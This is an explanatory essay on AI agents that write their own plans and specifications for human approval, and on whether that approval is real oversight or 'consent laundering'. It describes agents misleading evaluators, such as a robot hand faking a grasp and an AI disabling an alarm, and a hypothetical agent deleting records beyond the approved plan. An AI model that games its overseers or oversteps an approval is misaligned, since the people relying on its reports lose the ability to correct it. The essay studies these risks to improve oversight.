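# AI systems that draft their own instructions for human approval

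## What it means for an AI system to write its own instructions

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions as well as answer questions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as something that works inside an environment, such as a folder of files, a web browser or a company's email, and can act there. Most current agents are built around a language model. The model only produces text on its own, so developers add programs that let it open files, run commands and keep working for a long time without help.

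People usually give agents short instructions. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, a 2025 introduction to a toolkit for coding agents, gives the example of a developer who asks a model to add photo sharing to an app, which leaves the model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Increasingly, the agent writes a detailed version of the instructions itself, shows it to the person, and carries it out once the person accepts. People disagree about how much that acceptance means when the system that will do the work also wrote the instructions.

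### From a short request to a long instruction

Coding agents, which write and change software, show the sequence most clearly. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes what happens when a developer asks for a feature that needs a new component on the screen. The agent first reads related files to find where the component belongs, looks at how the neighbouring components work, and runs commands to trace how data moves between the screen and the server. Then it drafts a plan that lists the files it intends to change and how. The developer reads the plan and asks for revisions or makes them. The agent changes the code only after the developer accepts the plan.

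Felder and colleagues treat such a plan as a detailed prompt that the agent derives from the user's request. It has two readers, the agent that will execute it and the engineer who checks it.

A draft instruction is any text an AI system writes that will direct its own later work. The reviewer is the person the system asks to accept, change or reject the draft. Endorsement is the reviewer's acceptance, after which the system treats the text as authorised.

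Feng and colleagues imagine a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They keep the request and the model the same and vary only the role that the agent's design gives the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the research herself and calls on the agent for help along the way. A collaborator gets a draft plan from the agent and edits it directly. A consultant also gets a plan, which in their example starts with a broad literature review and ends with a search for data, but she can only tell the agent what she would like changed, and the agent rewrites it. Feng and colleagues stress that developers choose the user's role, so even a very capable agent can be designed to leave the planning to its user.

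### Five kinds of draft

Current products show people five kinds of draft, which differ considerably in how much they cover and how long they last.

The plan is the most familiar kind of instruction that an AI system writes for itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which, according to Anthropic, Claude can read files, run exploratory commands and write a plan, but cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. This block does not hold in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can approve the plan and let the agent run with few interruptions, approve it and review each edit, or send the agent back to planning with comments. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Approval takes very little effort. Pressing Shift+Tab while the approval prompt is open approves the plan, although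 the same shortcut switches between modes elsewhere in the program.

A specification sets out what a piece of work must do, in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, turns a user's idea into three files, which cover requirements, technical design and tasks. Kiro's *Specs* describes a review at each phase, where the user can comment on exact passages before moving on. A faster option, Quick Spec, generates all three files with no approval gates, and Kiro's documentation recommends it for features that the user already understands well. GitHub's toolkit works similarly, and GitHub tells users, "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right."

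An agent can expand a short request into much longer instructions. In *How to write a good spec for AI agents*, Osmani (2026) suggests that a developer start with a sentence or so asking for a web app where users can track their tasks, with accounts, a database and a simple interface. The agent might reply with an overview, a list of features, a choice of technologies and a data model. Osmani tells the developer to correct this draft before any coding starts and to save it as the "source of truth" for both of them. The saved draft contains many decisions that were not in the original request.

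Plans and specifications mostly serve one project. A context file is a standing set of instructions that an agent reads at the start of each task, so a mistake in it can affect every task. In Claude Code, this file is called CLAUDE.md. The /init command has Claude study the code and write a first version with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. Anthropic also describes "auto memory", notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences and loads at the start of every conversation. Claude treats both as context, not enforced settings, so their wording affects how reliably it follows them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has an /init command. OpenAI's *Best practices* tells users to edit the file it produces and recommends that the file cover what "done" means and how to verify the work. A prompt that an agent writes for a single job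 also serves as instructions, but only for that job.

An agent that proposes a goal acts before the person has asked for anything. If the user turns the feature on, Google's coding agent Jules can scan a project and suggest tasks. According to Google's *Suggested Tasks*, a card shows the context and rationale, and the user can click a Start button to accept. The feature is experimental and so far looks only for "TODO" comments, the notes that programmers leave in code about unfinished work, so each suggestion is based on something a person wrote. Replit's agent suggests a wider range of tasks. According to Replit's *Follow-up task suggestions*, it proposes new features, speed improvements and refinements after each finished task, and the user can start one without opening its plan. Proactive agents are also spreading beyond programming. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched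 one, called Dots, for its Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended it to Plus subscribers on December 2.

The smallest draft is the permission prompt, a request to approve one action, such as running a command or sending a file. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This counts as an instruction written by AI because the agent composes the command and the user's approval turns it into an order. Many users now see fewer of these prompts because, in current versions, Anthropic starts interactive sessions by default in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

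### The draft as a yardstick

Someone who reviews a draft instruction has less to go on than someone who checks finished work. A client who commissions a translation can compare it with the original, which the translator did not write. The reviewer of a draft instruction has no result to examine yet, so she can only judge what it is likely to produce. Once she approves the instruction, it directs the work and also becomes the standard against which she, the agent or an automatic test will later check that work.

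OpenAI's Codex has a Goal mode, in which a user sets an objective and the agent pursues it over a long stretch. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the wording of the goal is the agent's first instruction and also the test of whether the work is finished. Codex relies on that wording when it chooses the next step and when it decides whether to stop. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* calls a goal a "user-controlled completion contract". That label fits well enough when the user writes the goal, for instance by asking for a home page that responds within one second. For goals that are harder to define, OpenAI recommends that the user first ask Codex to shape the goal in plan mode. In that case, the agent helps write the goal, works towards it, and decides whether it has been met.

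Kiro takes general rules from the written requirements, such as the rule that whenever any user adds any car to their favourites, the car must appear in that user's list. It then generates hundreds or thousands of random cases to try to break each rule. This is a good way to find bugs that nobody would have thought to look for, but it does not help with a requirement that was wrong from the start. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* warns that a rule that is too weak or wrong will pass while the software still misbehaves. An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly says that when an agent faithfully executes a flawed specification, the code can look coherent and pass the checks. To diagnose the problem, the team then has to examine the code and the reasoning behind it together.

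A draft can still be a useful standard. The reviewer knows things that never went into it, and she still has her original request to compare it with. She can also catch a misreading earlier, since without a plan, as Felder and colleagues point out, it shows up only at the last stage, in the code. But she has to keep her own idea of success separate from the draft's, even though the draft is longer, more detailed and more recent than her request.

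### Where the wish and the outcome can part

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to cut the storage costs of her firm's shared folder. The agent measures the folder, looks up when each file was last opened, and drafts a plan to delete every file that nobody has opened for a year. Those files include records that nobody has needed to open, but that the firm must keep by law in case a regulator or a court asks for them.

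The draft could have reached her in other forms. If the agent had noticed the rising bill and suggested the clean-up unprompted, the draft would have been a proposed goal. If it had been saved in a context file, the one-year rule would apply to every future clean-up. As a permission prompt, it might have appeared as a single delete command followed by a very long list of file names.

There are four places where what she wants and what she gets can come apart.

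The draft may misstate her wish. She wants a smaller bill at a firm that still meets its legal duties, but she didn't mention the duties because any colleague would know about them. The agent found nothing about those duties in the folder and took "unopened" to mean "unneeded". Programmers regularly run into this problem. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. One described a plan that could never have worked because of a network constraint that another team had recorded deep in its own wiki. Another spoke of constraints that existed only "in someone's head".

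Or the draft may change what she wants. Suppose she began with no particular method in mind and would have been happy to move old files to cheaper storage. The plan mentions only deletion, alongside an attractive saving. After reading it, she wonders only whether the cut-off should be one year or two, and when she approves, she sincerely wants a purge. This is less clearly a failure than the other cases, because people often find out what they want by seeing a proposal. OpenAI even advises users with only a rough idea to have Codex interview them and challenge their assumptions. The problem here is that the plan left out cheaper storage without anyone having decided against it.

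The reviewer may misunderstand the draft. For example, she might read a line about removing inactive files and take "remove" to mean "move to the archive" when the agent meant "delete". The next line makes the meaning clear, but she may not read it closely, particularly if she is prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount signs that it is wrong.

Finally, the agent may depart from the approved plan. In this version, she catches the problem, adds a line exempting the legal records, and approves the corrected plan. The agent then writes a delete command whose file pattern also matches those records. Or it finishes the list, finds that the saving is smaller than it had forecast, and goes on to delete files that were not in the plan. Both cases lack binding, which means that the agent does what was approved and nothing else.

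The firm loses the same records in all four versions, but comparing the deleted files with the approved plan would expose the problem only in the version where the agent departed from the plan. In the other three, the agent can truthfully report that it deleted exactly what the plan listed and that the bill went down. The versions also need different remedies. Plainer wording might have kept the manager from misreading "remove", but it would not have helped where the agent didn't know about a law.

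People who build and study these systems disagree about what the manager's approval is worth. Some regard it as real control, because she saw the proposal before anything happened and could have changed or refused it. Others regard it as consent laundering, because the system obtains an endorsement that lacks the conditions of real consent and so makes its own choice look like hers. Still others would leave most routine approvals to an automatic check and save her attention for the few decisions that need it.

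## The view that approving a draft is real control

People who see approval as real control can accept that the office manager didn't write the plan or understand every line of it. Their argument starts with how hard it is to write good instructions.

### Why people let the agent write first

Most people cannot write a complete instruction for anything complicated. They know what they want well enough to object when they see it going wrong, but much of that knowledge comes to mind only when prompted. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems on human judgements, starts from the difficulty of writing down an objective that users often understand only implicitly. It relies on the hope that, for many tasks, judging results is easier than producing them.

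Designers of shared planning tools apply the same idea to plans. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. If a request is unclear, the lead agent asks a question. Otherwise it drafts a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit directly or by sending a message. The agents start only when the user presses "Accept" or types the word.

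Suppose a user asks for a charger for her Surface laptop, and the plan begins by searching Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger, she corrects that step. Her request was clear, but she might never have thought to name a shop until she saw the wrong one.

An agent may work for minutes or hours, so it also helps that users can correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts, when it is much easier to fix. Mozannar and colleagues offer these benefits as hypotheses. To get them, they write the plan as a list of sentences, even though a Python program could express more, because users would find a program harder to read.

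A plan can also replace many small approvals. An agent that asks before every command may interrupt a long job hundreds of times, each time with a fragment that means little alone. A plan puts the fragments together, so the office manager sees a purge of the whole folder where she might otherwise have seen one delete command after another. This appeals strongly to advocates of specification-driven development, in which agents build software from a written specification that people keep revising. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, reports that the largest gains in speed come in teams whose agents can run alone for long periods, and he credits specifications with making that possible. (He is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, and Amazon makes Kiro.) One engineer told Felder and colleagues that his early attempts without a plan had produced "a huge changeset that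 I cannot review".

Some small approvals remain. Magentic-UI still asks before high-stakes actions, such as paying for a booking.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In the mid-2010s Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a version of this idea for much more capable systems. Many researchers expected advanced AI to pursue goals and worried that people would get the goals slightly wrong. Christiano proposed an agent that chooses its actions by how highly a human overseer would rate them.

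At each step, the agent considers the actions open to it and predicts the rating, from 0 to 1, that the overseer would give each one if she understood the situation and had a few hours to think about it. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating and observes what happens. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises E[*r*(*a*)], where *r*(*a*) is the overseer's rating and E is the agent's expectation, given what it knows. Consequences affect the agent's choice only through the overseer's rating. If she expects an action to turn out badly, she rates it low.

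Christiano thought this design would tolerate mistakes. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from the people who might correct it, but an approval-directed agent with a lazy overseer would merely do sloppy work, which she would soon notice. Nobody has to state in advance everything that people care about, because in an unforeseen situation the agent does whatever the overseer would favour. The drawback is that the agent acts only on ideas that look good to both it and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

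The ratings also have to reflect what is at stake. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will collapse. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent crosses. To make it wait, she would need a finer scale than yes or no, so that she could rate a needless wait at about 0.99, almost as high as a safe crossing, and driving onto a collapsing bridge at 0.

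Current coding agents draft a whole plan and ask a person to approve it, whereas Christiano's agent predicts the answer its overseer would give after hours of thought. One engineer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed spent less than five minutes reviewing a plan.

### What the overseer has to know

Approval controls an agent only as well as the overseer can judge its proposals. Christiano called this the problem of informed oversight and held that the overseer needs to know what the agent knows about its proposal.

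His example is an owner who wants an AI system to protect her from attack and rewards it whenever she appears not to have been attacked. Training then favours actions that make her think she is safe. Disabling her alarm does this as reliably as stopping the attackers, and she will approve it if the system understands the alarm better than she does.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, states the condition formally. *U*(*y*) is the true value of an action *y* to the overseer, and *B*(*y*) is the reward she gives it. If *B*(*y*) is an "efficient" estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to the agent, roughly meaning that the agent cannot predict her errors, then the agent can do no better than try to maximise *U*. Once it can predict them, it can also score well by finding actions that she overrates. According to Arbital, the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer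 is smarter than the agent. She may still lack a relevant fact. A brilliant critic, for example, may well praise a copied painting as new if she has never seen the original.

An agent can mislead its evaluators without setting out to deceive them. In a 2017 experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but this looked like a grasp, so the evaluators rewarded it.

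People misjudge their own plans too, but an agent's plan carries an additional risk. Christiano argued that someone who works out a sophisticated plan herself understands why it should work, while a powerful search for plans she will like can find one that appeals to her only because of something she has missed. She could reject every plan she doesn't understand, but then she would lose those that are good for reasons only the agent can see. I therefore doubt that an Accept button is sufficient.

 

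### Approving without understanding everything

People routinely authorise work they do not fully understand, and a defender of approval can use a less demanding standard than Christiano's. Under this standard, called justified delegation, a person authorises a particular proposal on its stated terms and evidence without understanding every detail.

A homeowner exercises this kind of control when she accepts an electrician's quotation. The quotation lists the rooms, the price and the finishing date, and promises an independent inspection. Her acceptance covers only that job. She couldn't choose the right cable herself, but she can hold the electrician to the terms, and the inspector can check the technical work that she can't judge.

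*Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for software. Agents investigate, write and test, and then a person reviews the evidence and gives a verdict, such as shipping, blocking or narrowing the work. Osmani expects someone to be able to explain what changed, why it was safe and what will happen if they are wrong. He argues that an agent cannot take on that duty because only people bear the consequences.

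Osmani's verdict comes after the work, when test results and logs are available. Someone reviewing a plan has little beyond the agent's account of its own investigation, so the draft has to contain good reasons to accept it. Suppose the office manager's plan included the number and size of the files and the fact that the agent had checked only their dates, and kept every deleted file recoverable for ninety days. She would then have decent grounds to accept it, even if she had no idea how the agent read the dates. If the plan included only a promised saving, she would be approving much more, because she would be trusting the agent in general.

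### When recognising is easier than specifying

The claim that recognising a bad plan is easier than writing a good one holds up well when the error is in the text and the reviewer knows something that contradicts it. The Amazon step is one example, and the word "delete" where the office manager expected "archive" is another. She can catch that error by comparing one line with what she already knows.

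When the draft omits something, she has no line to check. To notice that the plan makes no exception for legal records, she has to compare it with her own idea of what a good plan would contain. Forming that idea is most of the work of writing a specification, and the draft was supposed to save her that work. The O'Reilly essay describes the usual case in software, where a specification covers what happens when everything goes well but has nothing useful on partial failures. Zaninotto (2025), in *Spec-Driven Development*, reports that agents often miss existing functions that a change should also update. A reviewer will catch that only if she already knows those functions exist.

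False premises are also hard to spot in a draft. "Nobody needs these files" reads the same whether or not it is true, so the reviewer has to look outside the draft to find out. The engineers Felder and colleagues interviewed often checked whether the agent had understood their request, but not whether its proposal would work. Unfamiliar code made the second check especially hard. Their reviews could catch misreadings, which is valuable, but a plan could pass them and still rest on a mistake about the system.

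Better drafting can reveal some of these errors. O'Reilly's essay recommends asking the agent to include its assumptions, its open questions and what it will not attempt. A line such as "I assumed that no law requires the firm to keep these files" would have given the office manager a chance to recognise the error. The draft would still omit any assumption that the agent failed to identify.

### The dispute over long specifications

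Reviewers are likely to miss even an obvious error if it is on page thirty of a draft. Several experienced developers who tried specification-driven tools in late 2025 complained about this.

Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four "user stories", or short statements of what a user needs, with sixteen acceptance criteria. GitHub's toolkit gave her many repetitive files in Markdown, a simple text format. "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files," she wrote. Zaninotto cites a developer who wanted a time-tracking app to show the current date and got eight files and 1,300 lines of text. Zaninotto found basic mistakes hidden in wordy, expert-sounding prose. Because the design documents already contained code, developers had to review code both before and after the agent ran. He also doubts that many people are qualified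 to review these documents, since it takes a business analyst to catch errors in the requirements and a developer to catch those in the design. Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) describes rebuilding one feature of a hobby app with GitHub's toolkit, a process that involved "a sea of markdown documents" and long waits.

The critics often compare this method to "waterfall" development, the older practice of writing complete requirements and designs before any code. Brooker replies that they have misunderstood it. Nobody needs to write the whole specification up front, and he thinks they probably shouldn't. People discover requirements as they go, so they revise the specification and the agent updates the code to match. Requirements also conflict, and he leaves those conflicts to experienced people to settle. *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, from the American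 insurer GEICO, adds that code is now easy to produce, but knowing what to produce and checking it are still hard. On this view, people who read specifications are spending their time on the hard part of the job.

This answers the objection about rigidity fairly well. It does much less to answer the objection about length, because people can revise a specification every week and still find it tedious to read.

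Some of the disagreement is about the size of the job. The critics mostly tried small features, and Böckeler warned that the tools were changing fast and that a fair test would take much longer. The engineers who spoke to Felder and colleagues often skipped planning for small changes and saved it for large features and unfamiliar systems. But the same complaint has been made about later tools and larger jobs. Eisele, in *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, describes a workflow in which plans could reach 1,000 lines. Engineers reviewed the plans and treated the code almost like the output of a compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run. When the code differed from the plan, someone had to read the code to work out what had happened. Eisele wants a short "change brief" instead, covering the intended outcome, the decisions that need human judgement,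 the constraints that differ from today's and the tests for the riskiest parts. The team discards most of it once the change ships.

The critics do not object to written instructions in themselves. Böckeler often writes some form of specification before she hands work to an agent. Zaninotto, who goes further than most, built a 3D sculpting tool with Claude Code in about ten hours without a specification. He asked for one small feature at a time and corrected whatever came out wrong.

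His method takes the recognition argument a step further than the advocates do. If people judge what they can see better than what they have to describe, a working program gives them more to judge than a plan for one. That is a good reason to skip the plan when a mistake is easy to undo. A developer can throw away a bad feature and ask again, but the office manager cannot use this method to decide which of the firm's legal records to keep, because she cannot undo their deletion.

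## The view that approving a machine's own draft is consent in name only

The agent had no right to delete the firm's records until the office manager approved its plan. The philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power of consent "moral magic", because consent can turn a trespasser into a guest. Critics doubt that approval can have this effect when the agent wrote both the proposal and the reasons for it. They accept that the manager could have refused, but question whether approving the plan was her own decision.

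### What consent laundering means

People use "consent laundering" loosely, and researchers have not settled on a definition. Here it means making a system's choice look like a person's decision by getting that person's approval without the conditions for real consent. If the manager had understood the plan and freely agreed to it, there would be no laundering, even if the agent had written every word. Laundering can also be unintentional, since an agent that never found out about the firm's legal duties can produce the same result as one built to hide them.

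The nearest idea in the scholarly literature is "agency laundering". *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) explains it with a story about a university department chair who wants to abolish an unpopular subject. She has the power to do so but would rather avoid the anger of the people who teach it, so she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote her way. When the teachers complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

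In their definition, a person launders her agency when she is morally responsible for some matter, gives another person or process a causal part in it, and presents that part as having some reassuring quality, such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures her own role, so she fails to account properly for what happens.

Rubel and colleagues mostly discuss organisations that hide behind machines, but a company whose agent drafts its own instructions can also hide behind the user who approves them. The company is responsible for the agent's design, and by adding an approval button it gives the user a causal part in what the agent does. Suppose the company calls the user's click "human oversight" and later answers every complaint about lost records by pointing to that click. If it knew that users could not realistically judge such plans, its conduct fits the definition well.

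Several papers use similar terms for different problems. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) uses its title as the name for cases where the software that runs an agent does something other than what the person approved. In one example, a developer approves a command that saves her changes to a project's history, and a script already in the project adds a file she never meant to include. Consent laundering concerns the approval itself, so it can occur even when the agent follows the approved text exactly. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) describes browsing agents that answer cookie requests the user doesn't know about, so she has endorsed nothing. *Consent and Consent Theater* (Weingarden, 2025) discusses privacy forms that ask for consent only as a formality. Weingarden, a privacy officer, recalls hearing more than once that people would not consent if they understood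 the request.

### What real consent requires

In medical ethics, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two meanings of consent in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. In the first, a person consents when she intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. In the second, she consents when she satisfies an institution's rules, for example by signing a form.

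Genuine authorisation and formally valid consent can each exist without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her twin after long discussions with the doctors. She has genuinely authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect because the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one. Conversely, when hospital staff speak of "consenting the patient", they mean getting a signature, which may have no decision behind it. Pressing Accept on an agent's plan always satisfies the program's rule, but critics argue that it often isn't a genuine authorisation.

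Faden and Beauchamp also answer the crudest form of this charge well. For them it is "a matter of indifference where or how the proposal being authorized originates". Patients rarely draft their own treatment plans, but they can still consent to them. Critics therefore have to show that real consent becomes harder to give when the party seeking it writes the text, and there is a reasonable case for this under each of the usual conditions for consent.

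Consent normally begins with disclosure. Faden and Beauchamp treat disclosure as a means to understanding, so a doctor who becomes a patient may need none, and neither may an engineer who reviews a plan for a system she built. The office manager does need it, and the agent chooses what to tell her. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) makes this point about permission prompts, where the person approves a summary that the agent wrote. A doctor also chooses what to mention, but the law sets a minimum she must disclose, whatever she thinks matters. The manager's agent doesn't know that the firm must keep certain records, so it proposes deleting them and gives her no warning.

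Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand some of what the other party ought to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a patient who could follow her doctor's simple explanation but doesn't bother to try. The doctor is hard to blame for that, and some philosophers conclude that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. By that standard, a manager may validly consent to a short, plainly worded plan after only skimming it, but probably not to one that buries a warning among a thousand lines.

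The encyclopedia adds that a doctor who discovers a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should make some effort to explain it again. The doctor may notice the misunderstanding from the patient's questions or expression, but an agent receives the same click whether or not the manager understood its plan.

Weingarden doubts that consent is free when people have no reasonable alternative to giving it, as when an employee risks her job by refusing. Nobody forces the manager to accept the agent's plan, but an employee whose firm expects her to work at the agent's pace may be in a milder version of this position. He also objects to "bundled" consent, where people must accept a whole list of uses of their data or none. A plan with twenty steps and one Accept button is similar, although most tools let the user edit the steps. The agent also chooses which alternatives to include. If it shows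 the manager only the purge, the only other option she sees is to keep paying the old storage bill.

The last condition is the act of authorising itself. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish it from mere assent. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal goes along with the punishment but does not give permission for it. To authorise something, a person has to understand that she is taking on responsibility and giving somebody else the right to proceed. A reviewer who presses Accept because the box is covering her screen has not authorised anything, even if the program records that she has.

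### Consent as a useful fiction

Privacy law has struggled with similar problems since the 1990s. Solove (2024) describes two approaches in *Murky Consent*. In the United States, a company typically posts a notice about its use of personal data and treats people who do not opt out as having agreed. In the European Union, a company needs people to opt in, for example by ticking a box.

Solove thinks both approaches fail and that most privacy consent is a fiction. Hardly anyone reads the notices. Lawmakers have tried to shorten them, but a short notice leaves out the complications that matter, and even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with the data. Asking people to opt in produces so many requests that they give each one less thought. According to the IAPP's *Considerations for tackling agentic AI risks*, Anthropic policy official Ashley Zlatinov raised the same worry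 about agents, warning that asking users before every access could cause "consent fatigue".

Solove is right to limit his argument to privacy. A website visitor wants to read the page and has little interest in how the company will process her data. The plan covers work that the office manager asked for, so she has a much better reason to read it. She is also dealing with one agent, whereas a web user may get consent requests from thousands of organisations.

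His remedy may apply better to AI-drafted instructions than his diagnosis does. He would keep consent, because he thinks people should have some freedom to choose even when they choose badly or know too little. But the law would treat most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between full consent and none, and murky consent would give a company only a weak licence. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid unreasonable risks.

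Under rules like these, the manager's click would permit ordinary tidying but would not excuse destroying the legal records. Someone who asks for a smaller bill can reasonably expect her firm to stay within the law. Permanent deletion is also an unreasonable risk when the agent could have archived the files. Her hurried approval might therefore be enough for moving files but not for deleting them. Judging each action separately is more useful than giving a single verdict on whether she "really" consented.

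### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who review current agents are likely to get worse at it with practice. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues start with how companies design agents. The user has to pursue her goal while checking each step's accuracy, safety and possible consequences. Agents produce plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than she can read them, and the information is scattered across places that can change or disappear. She usually sees the agent's proposal before forming a view of her own, and people are more likely to agree with a recommendation when they see it first. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should start from what a person needs to stay attentive and understand the work, but instead build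 agents to show their processing on the agents' own terms.

Using the agent weakens the skills needed to review its work. This argument is based on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out an irony of automation: as a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in for the rare and difficult cases. Someone who lets an agent write all her database code will slowly lose the knowledge she needs to spot a dangerous database plan, and a beginner may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

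Their third step concerns training, where developers often use people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well. A tired reviewer tends to approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so training on her approvals may lead later agents to produce more such plans. Reviewers would scrutinize these even less, and the next round of approvals would be even worse evidence. Developers can cause this without intending to whenever they reward approval as a stand-in for careful, correct work.

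Mitchell and colleagues consider the reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that users only have to judge the documents a search engine returns, but are supposed to authorise an agent's actions as it works. This is much more demanding, because they have to keep track of a long plan while the agent carries it out. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another reply, that better explanations and logs would help. But explanations can be wrong, they can increase misplaced trust, and they don't help a reviewer who is tired after six hours of approving plans.

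The argument about skills is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from older automation, chatbots and essay writing, with only early results on coding agents. The training loop is a possibility they describe, and they do not show that it has changed any company's product. They still want human oversight, and suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, do some work unaided to keep in practice, and take turns. Organisations could plant known errors in agents' output to test whether reviewers catch them. If such measures work, the problem is how companies currently arrange approval, and a better arrangement could make that approval real.

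### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas this person protects the system and the reputation of the people who built it.

An approval button can easily put its user in that position. According to Faden and Beauchamp, someone who authorises an action generally takes on some or all of the responsibility for its consequences, provided that the other party carries it out properly. A hollow approval leaves the same record as a real one. After the firm loses its legal records, the log will contain the manager's name, the time of her click and a list of every file, even if there were forty thousand files and she had ten minutes to review them. Mitchell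 and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight already falls almost entirely on users. Companies tell users to review and double-check, but give them few of the means to do it well.

This weakens the argument, made by Osmani among others, that a person should give the verdict because only people bear the consequences. Bearing the consequences gives the manager a motive to look carefully, but it doesn't help her work out which of the forty thousand files a regulator might ask for.

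Still, some people who sign deserve the blame. If the plan had been one page long, with a clear line about legal records, and the manager had ignored that line, her employer could fairly hold her responsible. Her responsibility depends on whether she could have found the problem with reasonable care in the time she had.

### Judges who sign the winner's draft

Courts have argued for decades about judges signing findings drafted by the winning side's lawyers, a practice that closely resembles endorsing a draft instruction. After a trial without a jury, an American judge has to set out findings of fact and conclusions of law, and many judges ask those lawyers to write them. In *Unoriginal Sin* (2013), a law review article on judicial plagiarism, Douglas Richmond describes the practice as widespread and helpful to busy courts.

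The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A schoolteacher sued a city for sex discrimination after it hired a man instead of her to run its recreation programmes. The trial judge issued a memorandum announcing that she had won and giving the essential reasons, and asked her lawyer to write more detailed findings to match. The city objected at length, her lawyer answered, and the judge then issued the final findings. An appeals court overturned them, partly because it distrusted how the judge had prepared them.

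The Supreme Court restored the judge's decision. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on the subject, reprints the key passage. The justices criticised judges who copy findings written by the winning side word for word, especially when those findings state conclusions without citing evidence. They recognised that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But they held that copied findings are still the court's own, and that a higher court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong.

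The justices trusted these particular findings because the judge had supplied the framework, the losing side had used its chance to respond, and the final version differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. They saw no reason to doubt that it contained the judge's "own considered conclusions".

The rule and the explanation correspond roughly to Faden and Beauchamp's two kinds of consent. Under the rule, the judge's signature is enough to make the findings her own. The explanation depends on signs that she actually decided. The office manager easily meets the signature standard, but she supplied only a short request, heard no objections to the plan and changed none of it, so there is little sign of a considered decision. She would be much closer to the judge in *Anderson* if she had first written down that the firm must keep whatever the law requires, asked a colleague for objections and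 then rewritten the deletion step.

Editing alone is weak evidence of real consent, as another 1985 case in LLRX's collection, *Andre v. Bendix*, shows. The judge had adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, including its spelling mistakes, but had also made some 94 changes. The changes convinced the appeals court that the judge had read the brief, but it still ruled the findings inadequate. A reviewer can likewise correct small errors in a plan and leave its false premise in place.

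Some courts are stricter about opinions, in which judges explain their reasoning. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to accept an opinion that a judge had copied almost entirely from one side's proposal. The court wrote that an opinion proves to the parties that the judge "actively wrestled" with their arguments. This concern applies only partly to approving an AI's draft, because a judge owes reasons to the losing side, while a person who approves a plan for her own files usually owes them to nobody else.

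The comparison also makes human approval of an agent's draft look more independent than it often is. The judge in *Anderson* had heard witnesses from both sides before any lawyer began drafting, whereas a reviewer often knows the facts mainly from the agent's account.

### Lawyers and civil servants draft too

Defenders of approval can reply that people sign other people's drafts all the time. Clients sign contracts their lawyers wrote, and ministers sign letters and approve policies their officials prepared. If their signatures count as consent, the manager's should too.

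The reply shows that a borrowed draft can be the signer's own decision. But these signers don't rely only on their own reading of the draft. A lawyer has to put her client's interests before her own, and she can be sued or lose her licence if she doesn't. The client can also take the contract to another firm. British civil servants work under a code that requires honesty and objectivity. A minister can get a second opinion from another department, her political advisers or outside experts, and her opponents will look for mistakes after publication.

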